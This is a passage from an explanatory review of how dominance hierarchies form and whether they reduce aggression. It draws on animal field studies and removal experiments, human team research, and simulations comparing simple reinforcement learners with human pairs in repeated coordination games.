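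Two features of the analysis make this result more convincing. Dehnen and colleagues used a random 30% of the interactions to work out the ranks and the other 70% to study the targets, because using the same attacks for both would be partly circular. They repeated this with different random splits. They also compared each bird's choice of opponent with a random choice among the birds present at the time, since males of similar rank may spend more time near each other. Their data show who won each interaction but not who started it, so they had to assume that the winner did. They think this is safe because guineafowl rarely trade blows, and they left out the few full fights, most of which were between groups.

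A stable order therefore redirects aggression but doesn't end it. *Integrating behaviour, physiology, and immune response to social stress in fish* (2026), a review focused mainly on laboratory and farmed species such as zebrafish and salmon, similarly describes fish keeping their rank through repeated, stressful conflicts. The number of attacks can also be a misleading measure of the harm they do. If a group of birds replaces ten gapes with five chases, the count halves, but the birds use more energy and run a greater risk of injury.

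Low-ranked animals have other disadvantages too. Dominant guineafowl keep subordinates away from food, so the subordinates eat less, according to *Breeding-Related Changes in Social Interactions Among Female Vulturine Guineafowl* (2025). Counting only attacks would miss this loss, which could be greatest in the groups with the fewest attacks, where subordinates no longer approach the food.

### Experiments that disturb a group

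A. M. Guhl and W. C. Allee came closest to a direct test of whether stable ranks reduce fighting. In *Some Measurable Effects of Social Organization in Flocks of Hens* (1944), they compared flocks whose membership stayed the same with flocks in which they kept replacing hens, so that the rank order never had time to settle. Hens in the stable flocks pecked each other less, ate more and laid more eggs.

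Guhl and Allee chose which flocks to disturb, so the difference can't have arisen because peaceful hens keep their ranks longer. But replacing a hen both leaves a gap in the order and brings in a stranger. The hens might have pecked the newcomer because they didn't know her, even if everyone's rank had been clear from the start. The experiment shows that stable membership reduces pecking, and ranks are one likely reason.

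In *Social behaviour studies on domestic animals. I. Hens in laying cages*, James and Foenander (1961) ranked neighbouring hens by letting them meet in pairs. Rank affected early egg production by delaying sexual maturity, but it didn't appear to affect how intensively the hens laid after that. James and Foenander concluded that the social effect apparently occurred only when the birds were first housed. If so, much of the harm occurs while the order is forming, as most of the damage did in Leimar and Bshary's simulations.

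Other researchers have removed the animals that break up fights. In captive groups of pigtailed macaques, a monkey from south-east Asia, a few powerful individuals end other monkeys' disputes, often without taking sides. Biologists call this policing. Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, studied a captive group of 84 in which three adult males and the top female did most of the policing. These four averaged 34.5 effective interventions each, compared with 5.8 for the other adults and near-adults.

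About once every two weeks, on a randomly chosen day, the researchers shut the three males indoors for ten hours. They left the top female in place because removing her might have upset the ranks of the other females. Over the same 20 weeks, they recorded 78 hours of behaviour without the males and 156 hours on ordinary days. They then compared each remaining monkey's behaviour under the two conditions.

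| Average per remaining monkey | Males present | Males removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of one-on-one aggression | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Rate of aggression when joining others' fights | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Intensity of aggression when joining others' fights | 3.13 | 3.57 |
| Share of conflicts followed by friendly contact | 25% | 17% |

The rise in one-on-one aggression narrowly missed the significance threshold, which Flack and colleagues had adjusted for the number of tests, but the other three changes passed it. The monkeys also bit more, and played and groomed less.

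The totals suggest that without the three males, fights grew larger but not much more frequent. The researchers recorded 1,111 conflicts with the males present (7.1 per hour) and 570 without them (7.3 per hour). The aggressive interactions in these conflicts rose from 15.4 to 17.0 per hour. If the figures with the males present include fights involving the males themselves, the increase among the other monkeys was larger. Monkeys also joined one another in attacking a third party about twice as often without the males. These results fit the researchers' view that fights spread more easily when the males were gone.

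The ranks seem to have held. If the monkeys had been competing for the vacant places, those under attack should have fought back more, and subordinates should have attacked their superiors more. But the share of attacks that met with retaliation hardly changed, and of the 45 monkeys in the analysis, 30 attacked their superiors less when the males were away and only four did so more. The experiment is therefore evidence about policing, not about what happens when ranks become unstable. It also shows that a stable order isn't enough to keep aggression down, because aggression increased while the ranks held.

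Rank could still reduce fighting indirectly, by making policing possible. Pigtailed macaques acknowledge a more powerful monkey by silently baring their teeth, and within any pair the same monkey always gives this display. Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) found in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* that the three males received a disproportionate number of these displays. A monkey whose power everyone accepts can end a fight with a mild threat, or just by walking up. Fewer than 20% of conflicts received an effective intervention, so the males' presence alone may also have discouraged fighting.

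The 2006 analysis also used records from the same removals to measure opportunities lost to conflict, by counting how many partners each monkey groomed, played with and sat in contact with. Removing three sociable males automatically reduces the other monkeys' number of partners, so the researchers deleted the males from the records of ordinary days before comparing those records with days when the males were really absent. When the males were absent, the remaining monkeys had significantly fewer grooming and play partners than the deletion alone would explain. The number of monkeys they sat in contact with didn't change significantly.

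In the study by Flack and colleagues, aggression didn't increase when vets permanently removed a sick, low-ranking female near the end, which suggests that the effect depends on which monkey is removed. Earlier experimenters had also seen more aggression after removing top males but not after removing middle-ranking ones, although Flack and colleagues consider those experiments inadequately controlled. Their own evidence comes from one captive group and one observer, and each experimental removal lasted only ten hours. If the removals had lasted several weeks, other monkeys might have taken over the policing, or a struggle for the vacant ranks might have begun.

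### Teams of people

In human teams, hierarchy has been linked to more conflict, although it might be expected to keep the peace by making clear who decides. *Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness* (Lindred Greer, Bart de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08), and their members were slightly less willing or able to keep working together (−0.11). Greer and colleagues traced the harm to conflict within the teams and didn't find the expected gain in performance from better coordination.

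The correlations are very small. A correlation of −0.08 means that hierarchy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance, so a manager could learn little about a particular team's performance from its hierarchy. But the direction is the opposite of what the peace-keeping theory predicts. Hierarchy did more harm in teams with unstable membership and in those where ranks could easily change, which is at least consistent with the idea that unsettled ranks are worth fighting over.

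The result doesn't directly contradict the experiments with hens, because they made different comparisons. Guhl and Allee compared settled flocks with unsettled ones, and both kinds could form a pecking order. Greer and colleagues compared more hierarchical teams with more equal ones, and an equal team may have other conventions, such as taking turns or dividing up the work. Fixed ranks prevent no more fights than turn-taking does, so people who already share peacefully have little to gain from a hierarchy, and introducing one gives them something new to compete for.

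"Hierarchy" in a team is also broader than dominance. It can mean that members differ in formal authority or in how much respect they receive. An employee may defer to a manager because the company would otherwise fire him, and a team may defer to its best engineer because she is usually right. Neither case requires the fights and learned submission that settle rank between two hens.

### Strength, familiarity and crowding

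When a group has clear ranks and little fighting, rank is only one possible explanation for the peace. The most obvious alternative is strength. In *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* (2025), the fish formed hierarchies quickly, and rank followed body size. A small fish might yield to a large one because it can see the difference, as it would with a large stranger. Differences in size would then produce both the ranks and the peace, and the fish wouldn't need to remember anything about each other.

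In *Brains over brawn* (2014), Alcazar, Hilliard and colleagues found that social experience could overcome a size disadvantage in males of an African cichlid. An experimenter could use this to set up groups in which the smaller fish ranks higher. If those groups settled down as quickly as the others, a difference in size alone could not explain why groups settle down.

Temperament may also matter. *Aggressiveness predicts dominance rank in greylag geese* (2024) reports that individual geese differed consistently in aggressiveness, which the researchers tested partly by showing them a mirror. The more aggressive geese held higher ranks. A flock with a few aggressive birds and many timid ones could therefore have a clear order and few real fights because most birds avoid confrontation.

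Familiarity is harder to separate from rank, since animals usually need to know each other before they can have a stable relationship. The two weeks apart in the cichlid experiment erased both the fishes' memory of each other and whatever order depended on it. A better test would change the ranks within a group of animals that already know each other, for example by arranging for subordinates to win a few contests against their superiors. If fighting then increased, unfamiliarity couldn't be the cause.

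Crowding and food also affect how much animals fight. The greylag geese attacked each other significantly more when they were feeding, and the number of attacks rose with the number of birds feeding until it levelled off at about 25. Most attacks were between geese no more than 20 ranks apart. The researchers suggest that attacks don't keep rising as the flock grows because geese avoid challenging birds that rank far above them. Limited room around the food could also limit attacks, because only so many geese can reach it at once. Varying the space at the food while keeping the same flock would help distinguish these explanations. Similarly, a new group that calms down over its first few days might have settled its ranks, or it might only have had enough to eat.

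## Simulated animals that learn from winning and losing

In real groups, it is hard to separate the effects of strength from those of experience, because strong animals also win more often. In a simulation, researchers can make all the animals equally strong, or stop them from learning, and see whether ranks still form. H. G. Landau built the first such models in 1951. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2016) reports that he found differences in strength produced hierarchies like those in nature only when earlier wins and losses also affected later contests.

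The puzzle arises because a stronger animal still loses fairly often. Suppose three animals have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and an animal's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both contestants' strengths. The strongest beats the middle one 60% of the time. If a single contest settles each pair's relationship, the three form a cycle 20% of the time, only slightly less than the 25% expected from coin tosses. Even with strengths of 9, 3 and 1, they form a cycle 11% of the time. A group of ten contains 120 trios, and most of its members will be close to average strength, which makes cycles more likely.

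Repeated fights would reduce the problem. An animal that wins 60% of its fights against a rival has about a 98% chance of winning most of 101 fights. But if animals settle their relationship after one or two fights, the stronger one is less likely to come out ahead.

Winner and loser effects could solve the puzzle by making small differences grow. An animal that wins its first contest, perhaps by luck, becomes more likely to beat every other member of the group, while the loser becomes more likely to lose to them. As the gaps between strong and weak animals widen, cycles become less likely.

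Kura and colleagues describe simulations from 1997 in which Dugatkin switched the winner and loser effects on and off in groups of four animals. The winner effect alone produced linear hierarchies. With only the loser effect, one animal was clearly on top, but the order of the rest was unclear. With both effects, only the first place, and sometimes the second, was clear. The animals in these simulations never updated their first impression of an opponent's strength. In a later model, they could estimate an opponent's strength as it changed, and the hierarchies were linear even when the estimates were wrong.

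### DomWorld: winning makes winning easier

DomWorld is a program that Charlotte Hemelrijk has used since the late 1990s to simulate groups of animals. Its agents move about in unlimited space and head for the others when they are far away. In one version of the program, an agent attacks any other that comes within its personal space. In a more cautious version, it first simulates the fight and attacks only if it wins the simulation. Each agent has a dominance value, which represents its fighting power. If the two values are D₁ and D₂, the first agent's chance of winning is

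w = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the first agent wins if w is larger than that number. Its value then rises by (1 − w) × S, where the constant S represents the intensity of aggression. If the first agent loses, its value falls by w × S. The opponent's value changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the loser flees.

Suppose two agents fight, each with a value of 20, and S is 9. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so the winner gains 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 and the loser drops by 4.5, leaving them at 24.5 and 15.5. The winner would now win a rematch 61% of the time. It would also beat a third agent, still at 20, 55% of the time, while the loser would beat that agent only 44% of the time. If the winner also wins the rematch, its value rises by only 3.5, because the result was expected. If the loser wins the rematch instead, both values shift by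 5.5, which puts the former loser slightly ahead.

Lindquist and Chase (2009) argued that winner and loser effects couldn't explain the linear hierarchies of hens. They suggested that hens keep track of the whole order, for example by inferring that A dominates C if A dominates B and B dominates C. Their version of DomWorld left out space. In *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022) tested whether this mattered by running the full model 14 times, with four agents and 518 interactions per run, to match the hen records. They also ran one version in which agents met at random and another in which dominance values never changed.

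| | Hens | Full model | Random meetings | Fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time that the hierarchy was linear | about 98% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Fights that reversed the pair's previous result | 2% | 3.9% | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| Fights in an unbroken series against one victim | 49% | 52% | 28% | 48% |

Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk raised S until the model's linearity matched the hens', so that match isn't independent evidence. The other two rows are more informative, because the researchers didn't tune the model to fit them. Their figures support their conclusion that space is essential for a stable hierarchy, but not that it is essential for a highly linear one. Agents that met at random had slightly more linear hierarchies than agents in the full model, but reversed their results twice as often. In the full model, losers drift to the edge of the group, so low-ranking agents meet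 high-ranking ones less often and have fewer chances to beat them.

In the version with fixed values, agents started with the final values from the full model, so they had the large differences that winning and losing had already produced. The result shows that large differences can keep a hierarchy nearly linear, which doesn't contradict Landau. It doesn't show that strength alone is enough without those earlier wins and losses.

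DomWorld also differs from the hens. About half of the hens' reversals came in the first 60 interactions, compared with 9% of the model's. A hen sometimes pecked the same victim about 120 times in a row, while the longest series in the model was 17. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest that the cage may explain the hens' long series, because the victims couldn't get away. Still, the agents form a linear order without knowing what the order is, so a linear order alone doesn't show that hens reason about rank, although they might.

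The version of DomWorld that van Haeringen and Hemelrijk ran can't explain why ranks would reduce fighting. Its agents attack whoever comes close, however often they have lost, and fighting has no cost apart from a lower dominance value. In the cautious version, an agent with a 10% chance of winning attacks only 10% of the time, but its rival attacks 90% of the time. If both get equally many chances to attack, they fight on half of those occasions, just as two equals would. (A "fight" in the model can be as mild as one animal approaching and the other backing away, but the agents don't choose between mild and serious fights.)

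Kura and colleagues let their simulated animals retreat. The animals all start equally strong, and each fights only if the ratio of its strength to its opponent's is at or above a threshold. If a win multiplies an animal's strength by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9, the loser is 0.82 times as strong as the winner after one fight and 0.67 times as strong after a second defeat. An animal with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore fight again after the first defeat and retreat after the second. Kura and colleagues found that selection favours a single best threshold in each scenario, and that a hierarchy then forms quickly and the fights stop. But the payoff in their basic model is the logarithm of an animal's strength, so an animal benefits from winning even if it gains no food or offspring.

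### Leimar's model: learning whom to fight

Olof Leimar's *The Evolution of Social Dominance through Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulates animals that learn when to give way. Leimar and Bshary extended the model a year later. In each round of a contest, two animals get a rough impression of which of them is the better fighter, then choose between aggression and submission. In Leimar and Bshary's version, about half of the variation in these impressions comes from real differences in fighting ability, and the rest is error. A contest ends when one animal has been aggressive and the other submissive for several rounds in a row. It also ends, as a draw, when both have been submissive for several rounds.

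An animal feels a reward for being aggressive. If both animals are aggressive, they fight, and each also feels a penalty that depends on their relative ability. If one is 0.5 units weaker (one standard deviation of ability in the model), a round of fighting does e^0.5 = 1.65 units of damage to the weaker animal and e^−0.5 = 0.61 units to the stronger one. The penalty each animal feels follows the same formula, with some random variation.

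After each round, the animal compares its net reward with what it expected. Suppose the weaker animal expected zero, but received a reward of 0.5 for aggression and a penalty of 1.65. The round was 1.15 worse than expected, so the animal lowers its estimate of such rounds' value and becomes less likely to be aggressive. Computer scientists call this actor-critic learning. The "critic" is the estimate, and the "actor" is the set of preferences it helps to correct. Animals can also learn by watching others' contests.

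Learning about one opponent carries over to others because an animal's preference for aggression has two learned parts:

preference = f × (general part) + (1 − f) × (part for this opponent).

The number f is the degree of generalisation. Suppose an animal starts out equally likely to be aggressive or submissive, then loses to one rival until both parts of its preference have fallen by 2. Preferences are measured in log odds, so the animal is now aggressive towards that rival only 12% of the time. Towards a stranger, only the general part has changed. If f is 0.2, the preference falls by 0.4 and the animal is aggressive 40% of the time. If f is 0.5, it is aggressive 27% of the time. Winner and loser effects therefore occur because f is above zero. If f were zero, an animal would treat every stranger as though it had never fought before.

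The animals learn within a lifetime, while natural selection shapes how they learn. Nine traits evolve, including the speed of learning, the initial tendency to be aggressive, the weight an animal gives to its impressions, how rewarding aggression feels, and f. Leimar and Bshary simulated 2,000 groups of eight competitors over many thousands of generations. *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* uses a later version of the model, in which f averaged about 0.08 in one of six cases. At that level, the animal in the example would still be aggressive towards a stranger 46% of the time, so it learns mostly about individuals.

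There may be a good reason to generalise so little. Leimar and Bshary report that in the 2021 model, very strong winner and loser effects can slow the formation of a hierarchy or even prevent it, especially in larger groups. In DomWorld, by contrast, raising S made hierarchies more linear. This is probably because winning makes a DomWorld agent more likely to win again, so one agent still loses when two frequent winners fight. In Leimar's model, winning makes an animal less willing to yield, and if two frequent winners meet, neither may give way.

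### When losers opt out

Leimar and Bshary varied how much an animal gains from its rank. Each group has 16 offspring to divide among its eight competitors. If all eight survive and 20% of the offspring are reserved for the top animal, the other 80% are split equally. Each animal then gets 1.6 offspring, and the top animal gets 3.2 more, for a total of 4.8. If the whole division depends on rank in this way, the top animal gets all 16. Biologists call such inequality reproductive skew.

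The animals lost more from fighting when rank decided a larger share of the offspring, and when that share went mainly to the top ranks. When only the top animal gained from its rank but most offspring didn't depend on rank, the lowest-ranked animals fought less than the top ones, and some submitted in their first contest with an opponent. Each of the lowest-ranked animals had 1.6 offspring to protect and little chance of winning the top animal's extra 3.2. Animals with nothing to protect had more reason to keep fighting, much as in Grafen's desperado effect.

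To measure winner and loser effects, Leimar and Bshary let each survivor recover from its injuries and then matched it against a stranger of equal ability. Top-ranked animals won more than half of these contests. Low-ranked animals lost more than half, giving up contests they had an even chance of winning. The loser effect was strongest where opting out made the most sense. In the model, giving up is still the better policy overall for a weak animal, because most of the opponents it meets in its own group are stronger.

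Opting out also makes the lower ranks less clear. The average correlation between rank and fighting ability was between 0.85 and 0.89 in most cases, but only 0.75 to 0.80 when the top animal took all the benefits of rank. Leimar and Bshary suggest comparing species to see whether the lower ranks are less clear where skew is high and weak animals have other ways to reproduce.

Weak animals have a further reason to stop fighting early. In the model, every unit of damage lowers an animal's fighting ability by 0.02. If two animals that start half a unit apart in ability fight for 20 rounds, the gap grows to about 1.2 units. The weaker one then suffers 3.3 units of damage per round, twice as much as at the beginning.

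Leimar and Bshary argue that this loss of condition may explain why few animals die while establishing a hierarchy. When they removed it and left only the risk of death, they also made each unit of damage five times as deadly. The animals fought more and far more of them died, but the comparison doesn't show how many deaths the loss of condition prevented, because the increase in deadliness alone raises the risk of death for an animal with 50 units of damage from 2% to about 10%. In another test they removed every cost of fighting. No hierarchies formed because the animals never stopped fighting, as game theory predicts when a fight costs less than the prize is worth.

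### Sharing, dominance and finding out who is stronger

Animals in Leimar's model can't agree to share. In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019), two animals play Hawk-Dove for 1,000 rounds and split the prize whenever both play dove. The prize is worth 1, and a fight subtracts 0.1 from the winner's payoff and 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2 from the loser's. One animal may be more likely to win fights, and its chance of winning stays the same throughout.

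Hall and colleagues first assumed that both animals know the odds. They ran tournaments between 16 strategies, nine of which ignored the odds. Only one strategy was evolutionarily stable at all three costs. An animal using it plays tit for tat, copying its partner's last move, if both animals would rather fight than yield but it would gain more from sharing than from fighting. Otherwise it follows the equilibrium of the single-round game. If either animal could be the hawk in that equilibrium, the stronger one is. The table shows how two animals using this strategy behave, depending on how many fights the stronger one would win.

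| Loser's cost | They share | They keep fighting | The stronger takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50–64% | 64–82% | over 82% |
| 0.6 | 50–60% | never | over 60% |
| 1.2 | never | never | always |

If losing costs 0.2 and the stronger animal wins 70% of fights, it expects 0.57 from a fight, which is more than half the prize. The weaker one expects 0.13, which is more than it would get by yielding, so both prefer to fight. At the two lower costs of losing, a fight costs the pair 0.3 or 0.7 units in total, less than the prize is worth. Sharing was stable only at these costs, and only between similar animals, perhaps because retaliation works best as a threat when the animal would gain by carrying it out. Where fights cost more than the prize, dominance took over. None of the strategies was designed to take turns, so the tournament doesn't show whether dominance would have beaten turn-taking.

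Hall and colleagues then simulated animals that did not know their odds of winning and could learn them only by fighting. An unbiased learner starts out believing that every chance of winning is equally likely, and after m wins and n losses its average estimate is (1 + m)/(2 + m + n). Losing its first fight lowers this estimate from 1/2 to 1/3. If losing costs 1.2, an animal that relies on its average estimate should insist only if it expects to win at least half the time, so it now yields, stops fighting and learns nothing more. A stronger animal that would win 70% of fights therefore has a 30% chance of losing the first one and becoming the permanent subordinate.

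An optimistic learner avoids this trap. If it starts as though it had already won four fights, it gives up only after five straight defeats. The unbiased learners that relied on their average or median estimate did worse than the other learners. The most aggressive learners did worse than some others when fighting was most harmful. Under the best strategies, animals fought for a limited time, and for longer when they were evenly matched, before settling into a stable relationship.

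Learners failed against one very simple strategy, "Grim", which shares until its partner insists once and then plays hawk forever. A learner that fights to test its strength provokes endless retaliation, and usually ends up with less than if it had shared. An animal that already knew its odds of winning could invade a population of Grim players, but one that had to learn them by fighting could not. The conclusion that, when fights do little harm, sharing is stable only between similar animals therefore depends on the animals knowing the odds in advance.

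### Learners that exploit other learners

An animal can also gain by influencing what the others learn. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) begins with a game in which five players each earn one point for every other player that chooses the opposite action. If everyone chooses at random, each expects 2 points. If one player always makes the same choice, the other four learn to choose the opposite action two thirds of the time, at which point both actions earn them the same average score. The player who never changes then averages 8/3 points.

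The same reasoning applies to Hawk-Dove with V = 4 and C = 6. Suppose one of five animals always plays hawk and the others learn, but can't tell their opponents apart. The learners play hawk less often, 5/9 of the time instead of 2/3, so they still face hawk in two thirds of their contests. They earn 2/3 per contest, as before, but the animal that always plays hawk earns 11/9, nearly twice as much. If that animal always plays dove instead, the learners play hawk more often and its average falls to 2/9.

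McNamara and colleagues report from earlier work that selection therefore favours animals that overvalue the rewards of the more selfish action. Once all the animals do this, the group can suffer. Suppose they all overvalue the prize by 10% and underestimate the cost of a fight by 10%. If they settle at the mixture that seems right to them, they play hawk 81% of the time instead of 67% and fight in 66% of contests instead of 44%. The average loss per contest rises from 2.7 units to almost 4, the full value of the prize.

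Selection can also split a population into types. McNamara and colleagues simulated asexually reproducing animals in a game where each either searches for food or takes some of what others find. Some evolved a strong bias towards searching and others towards taking, while a third type remained flexible. In Hawk-Dove, selection for different biases was very weak, but selection for different fighting abilities was stronger. A distinct group of very poor fighters evolved that soon learned not to play hawk. Like Leimar and Bshary's animals that opt out, they stop trying to fight, but they also give up fighting ability in exchange for an advantage outside the contests. Selection for different types weakens as groups get larger, because each animal then has less influence on what the others learn.

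### Built-in rules and learned behaviour

These models differ greatly in how much the animals learn. In DomWorld, fixed rules control when an agent attacks. Hemelrijk built the winner and loser effects into the rule that determines who wins, so it isn't surprising that some agents come to dominate. The more interesting result is that space makes the hierarchy more stable. Hall and colleagues' animals learn the odds, but the researchers decided in advance how an animal acts on each estimate. In Leimar and Bshary's model, the animals learn whom to fight and the strength of the loser effect evolves, so opting out is a finding rather than an assumption, though it depends on a fixed link between rank and offspring.

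Leimar and Bshary's simulated animals also differ in fighting ability and get an impression of who is stronger before they have learned anything, so strength gives their ranks a starting point. Tibbetts, Pardo-Sanchez and Weise (2022) note in *The establishment and maintenance of dominance hierarchies* that individual attributes, conventions and group dynamics may all affect how a hierarchy forms in real animals.

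McNamara and colleagues show that learning can create differences between animals even when they are equally strong. Their earlier work, including *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks*, found that animals that learn quickly and interact with only a few others tend to specialise in one action, even if nothing distinguishes them at first. But playing hawk against everyone isn't enough for a hierarchy, in which an animal in the middle has to insist against some and yield to others. Rachum and colleagues used neural networks to test whether equally strong agents can learn to do this by recognising one another, without any built-in winner or loser effect.

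## Repeated two-player games: people and reinforcement learners compared

Two players are too few for a hierarchy, but their games can show whether learners settle on rank, turn-taking or neither. Researchers can also have pairs of people and pairs of programs play the same game. Several of these comparisons use the Battle of the Exes, which Hawkins and Goldstone devised for human pairs (*The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, 2016).

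### The Battle of the Exes

Two former partners take their coffee break at the same time, in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they go to different shops, the one at the better shop gets a payoff of, say, 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to the same shop, neither enjoys the break and both get 0.

This is close to Hawk-Dove, with the better shop as the insistent choice, but a player who yields to an insistent partner gets 1 instead of nothing. That makes a fixed rank easier to accept. If nothing assigns the roles, in equilibrium each player chooses the better shop two thirds of the time. They then collide in five rounds out of nine and average 2/3 each. Even a player who always gets the worse coffee therefore does better than one without a convention, whereas a permanent subordinate in the Hawk-Dove example did worse.

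Hawkins and Goldstone score a pair on three measures. Efficiency is the share of the available money that the pair earns. For fairness, they count how often each player got the better reward and divide the smaller number by the larger. They measure stability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, which is zero for an outcome that is certain and higher for less likely ones. The table gives the scores for three patterns that a pair can settle into.

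| Pattern | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player always gets the better reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The players alternate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| They collide every round | 0 | undefined (0/0) | 0 |

Another convention is possible if the better reward appears at random in one of two places. One player can always go to the first place and the other to the second, and chance evens out their rewards over time. Such a pair scores well on efficiency and fairness without taking turns.

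### How people played

Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people online and paired them up. Each player steered a marker towards one of two targets. One target was worth 1 cent, and the other was worth 2 cents in the low-stakes games (60 rounds) or 4 cents in the high-stakes games (50 rounds). Some pairs had to fix their choices in advance without seeing each other's, while others could watch each other approach and change direction on the way.

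Pairs that could change direction earned 84% of the available money, compared with about 70% for those with fixed choices. Choosing by coin toss would have earned them 50%. Fairness averaged 0.69 when players could change direction, and 0.62 (low stakes) or 0.51 (high stakes) when they couldn't. Only the high-stakes pairs with fixed choices were significantly less fair than the pairs that could change direction.

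Higher stakes led to more stable patterns, but only when players could change direction. At low stakes, these pairs could resolve each round separately. Hawkins and Goldstone compare this with pedestrians, who avoid each other without a rule, and drivers, who need one because a collision does much more harm.

These averages don't show how many pairs took turns. Two people tossing coins for 50 rounds would have an average fairness of about 0.74, higher than any of the four groups. The groups' scores also had two peaks to varying degrees, which suggests that some pairs shared evenly while in others one player dominated. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) report that some of the human pairs came close to perfect alternation.

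Seeing the partner move lets players avoid a collision, but it may also remove a reason to agree on a rule. Indiana University's *Disagreeing to Agree*, a plain-language account of the experiment, suggests that early clashes can give a pair the motivation and insight to develop a norm such as alternation. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) found that pairs playing a colour-matching game took longer to form a convention when they had more information. They varied whether players could see their partner's screen and whether they knew the structure of the task.

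### Learning programs in the same game

Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions*, built simulated robots with two layers of control. The upper layer is an actor-critic learner, like the animals in Leimar's model. Before each round, it uses only the robot's last result (better reward, worse reward or tie) to either send the robot toward one of the rewards or leave the decision to the lower layer. Remembering the last result is enough for turn-taking, since a robot can go for the worse reward after getting the better one and vice versa.

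The lower layer doesn't learn. It steers the robot towards rewards and away from the other robot. When choices are fixed in advance, only the upper layer operates. The table compares people with these learners. It uses the human averages that Freire and colleagues give, some of which differ slightly from the original averages.

| Condition | Efficiency (people / learners) | Fairness (people / learners) | Surprisal (people / learners) |
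|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices, low stakes | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 1.18 |
| Fixed choices, high stakes | 0.69 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 1.16 |
| Adjustable, low stakes | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 1.17 |
| Adjustable, high stakes | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 1.09 |

With fixed choices, the learners earned less than they would have by tossing coins. When they could adjust their choices, they matched people's efficiency, but Freire and colleagues had built collision avoidance into them. Robots missing either layer tied more often and earned less. The similar fairness scores aren't strong evidence that learners and people behaved similarly, because coin tosses also score well. Surprisal shows a clearer difference, with the learners' outcomes much less predictable than people's. Some pairs of robots still settled into turn-taking and others into dominance,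 most often when the stakes were high and they could adjust.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla studied Q-learning agents in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (2020, first presented in 2018). A Q-learner estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation, corrects the estimate after every step, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When each choice was final, two such agents could always learn to take turns if they gave future rewards almost full weight, learned slowly enough and played more than 100,000 rounds. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla say people need about 25 rounds. When the agents could change direction, they learned to put off the decision by endlessly switching back and forth.

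Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla then penalized agents for falling behind. They added up each agent's rewards over the last two rounds and subtracted a fraction α of the difference from the reward of the agent with the lower total. Suppose the rewards are 2 and 1 and α is 0.5. An agent that always gets the lower reward has a total of 2 while its partner has 4, so it loses 0.5 × 2 = 1 and its reward falls from 1 to 0. It then loses nothing by colliding. If the agents take turns, each has a total of 3 over any two rounds and neither is penalized. If the comparison covered only the latest round, an agent would be penalized every time it took its turn at the lower reward.

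Raising α from 0 to 0.5 brought fairness to 1 within 10,000 rounds, whether or not the agents could change direction. But a fairness of 1 doesn't prove that the agents alternated, because Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla also gave that score to any pair in which neither agent ever got the better reward. They report that agents could end up colliding forever.

### Taking turns on the road

A fixed rank is stable in the Battle of the Exes, so a pair can get stuck in it. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (2005), Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues studied a game in which a fixed rank isn't stable. Two drivers choose between a freeway and a side road. If both take the freeway, each gets 0 points. If only one does, that driver gets 300 and the other gets −100. If both take the side road, each gets −200.

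Each driver does better on the freeway whatever the other does. A driver who always takes the side road can gain 100 points by joining the other on the freeway, so a fixed ranking doesn't last. Turn-taking would give each driver an average of 100 points, but the driver whose turn it is to take the side road is tempted to do the same. In Hawk-Dove, a player who plays Hawk out of turn does worse immediately, whereas in the freeway game only the prospect of the partner's retaliation can make cheating unprofitable.

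Of 24 human pairs, 17 reached lasting turn-taking within about 300 rounds, three of them with turns longer than one round. The instructions had told players that both could average 100 points by varying their decisions. This hint made people change routes 75% more often than in control experiments.

Changing routes matters because most pairs discovered turn-taking by accident. If the two drivers change routes in shares r₁ and r₂ of the rounds, Helbing and colleagues calculate that the expected wait for a chance swap, in which the drivers exchange routes, is

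T = 2 / (r₁ × r₂).

If both drivers change routes in 20% of rounds, T is 50 rounds. If one of them changes in only 2%, T is 500, longer than the experiment. For four drivers who each change in 20% of rounds, the general formula gives about 1,670 rounds. Consistent with this, groups of four newcomers rarely managed to take turns within 300 rounds. But when two pairs that had already learned to take turns played together, they always succeeded quickly.

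Helbing and colleagues also built a learner that takes turns after a few hundred rounds. It stores one response to each situation and changes it if the results since the last similar situation fall below its recent average. It also makes random changes, but less often as its payoff approaches the best average the group can reach, and it stops making them once it gets there. Without random changes, turn-taking never emerged. The learner has an advantage over ordinary Q-learners because its stopping rule uses the best possible average, which they don't have.

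### Selfish and fairness-minded learners

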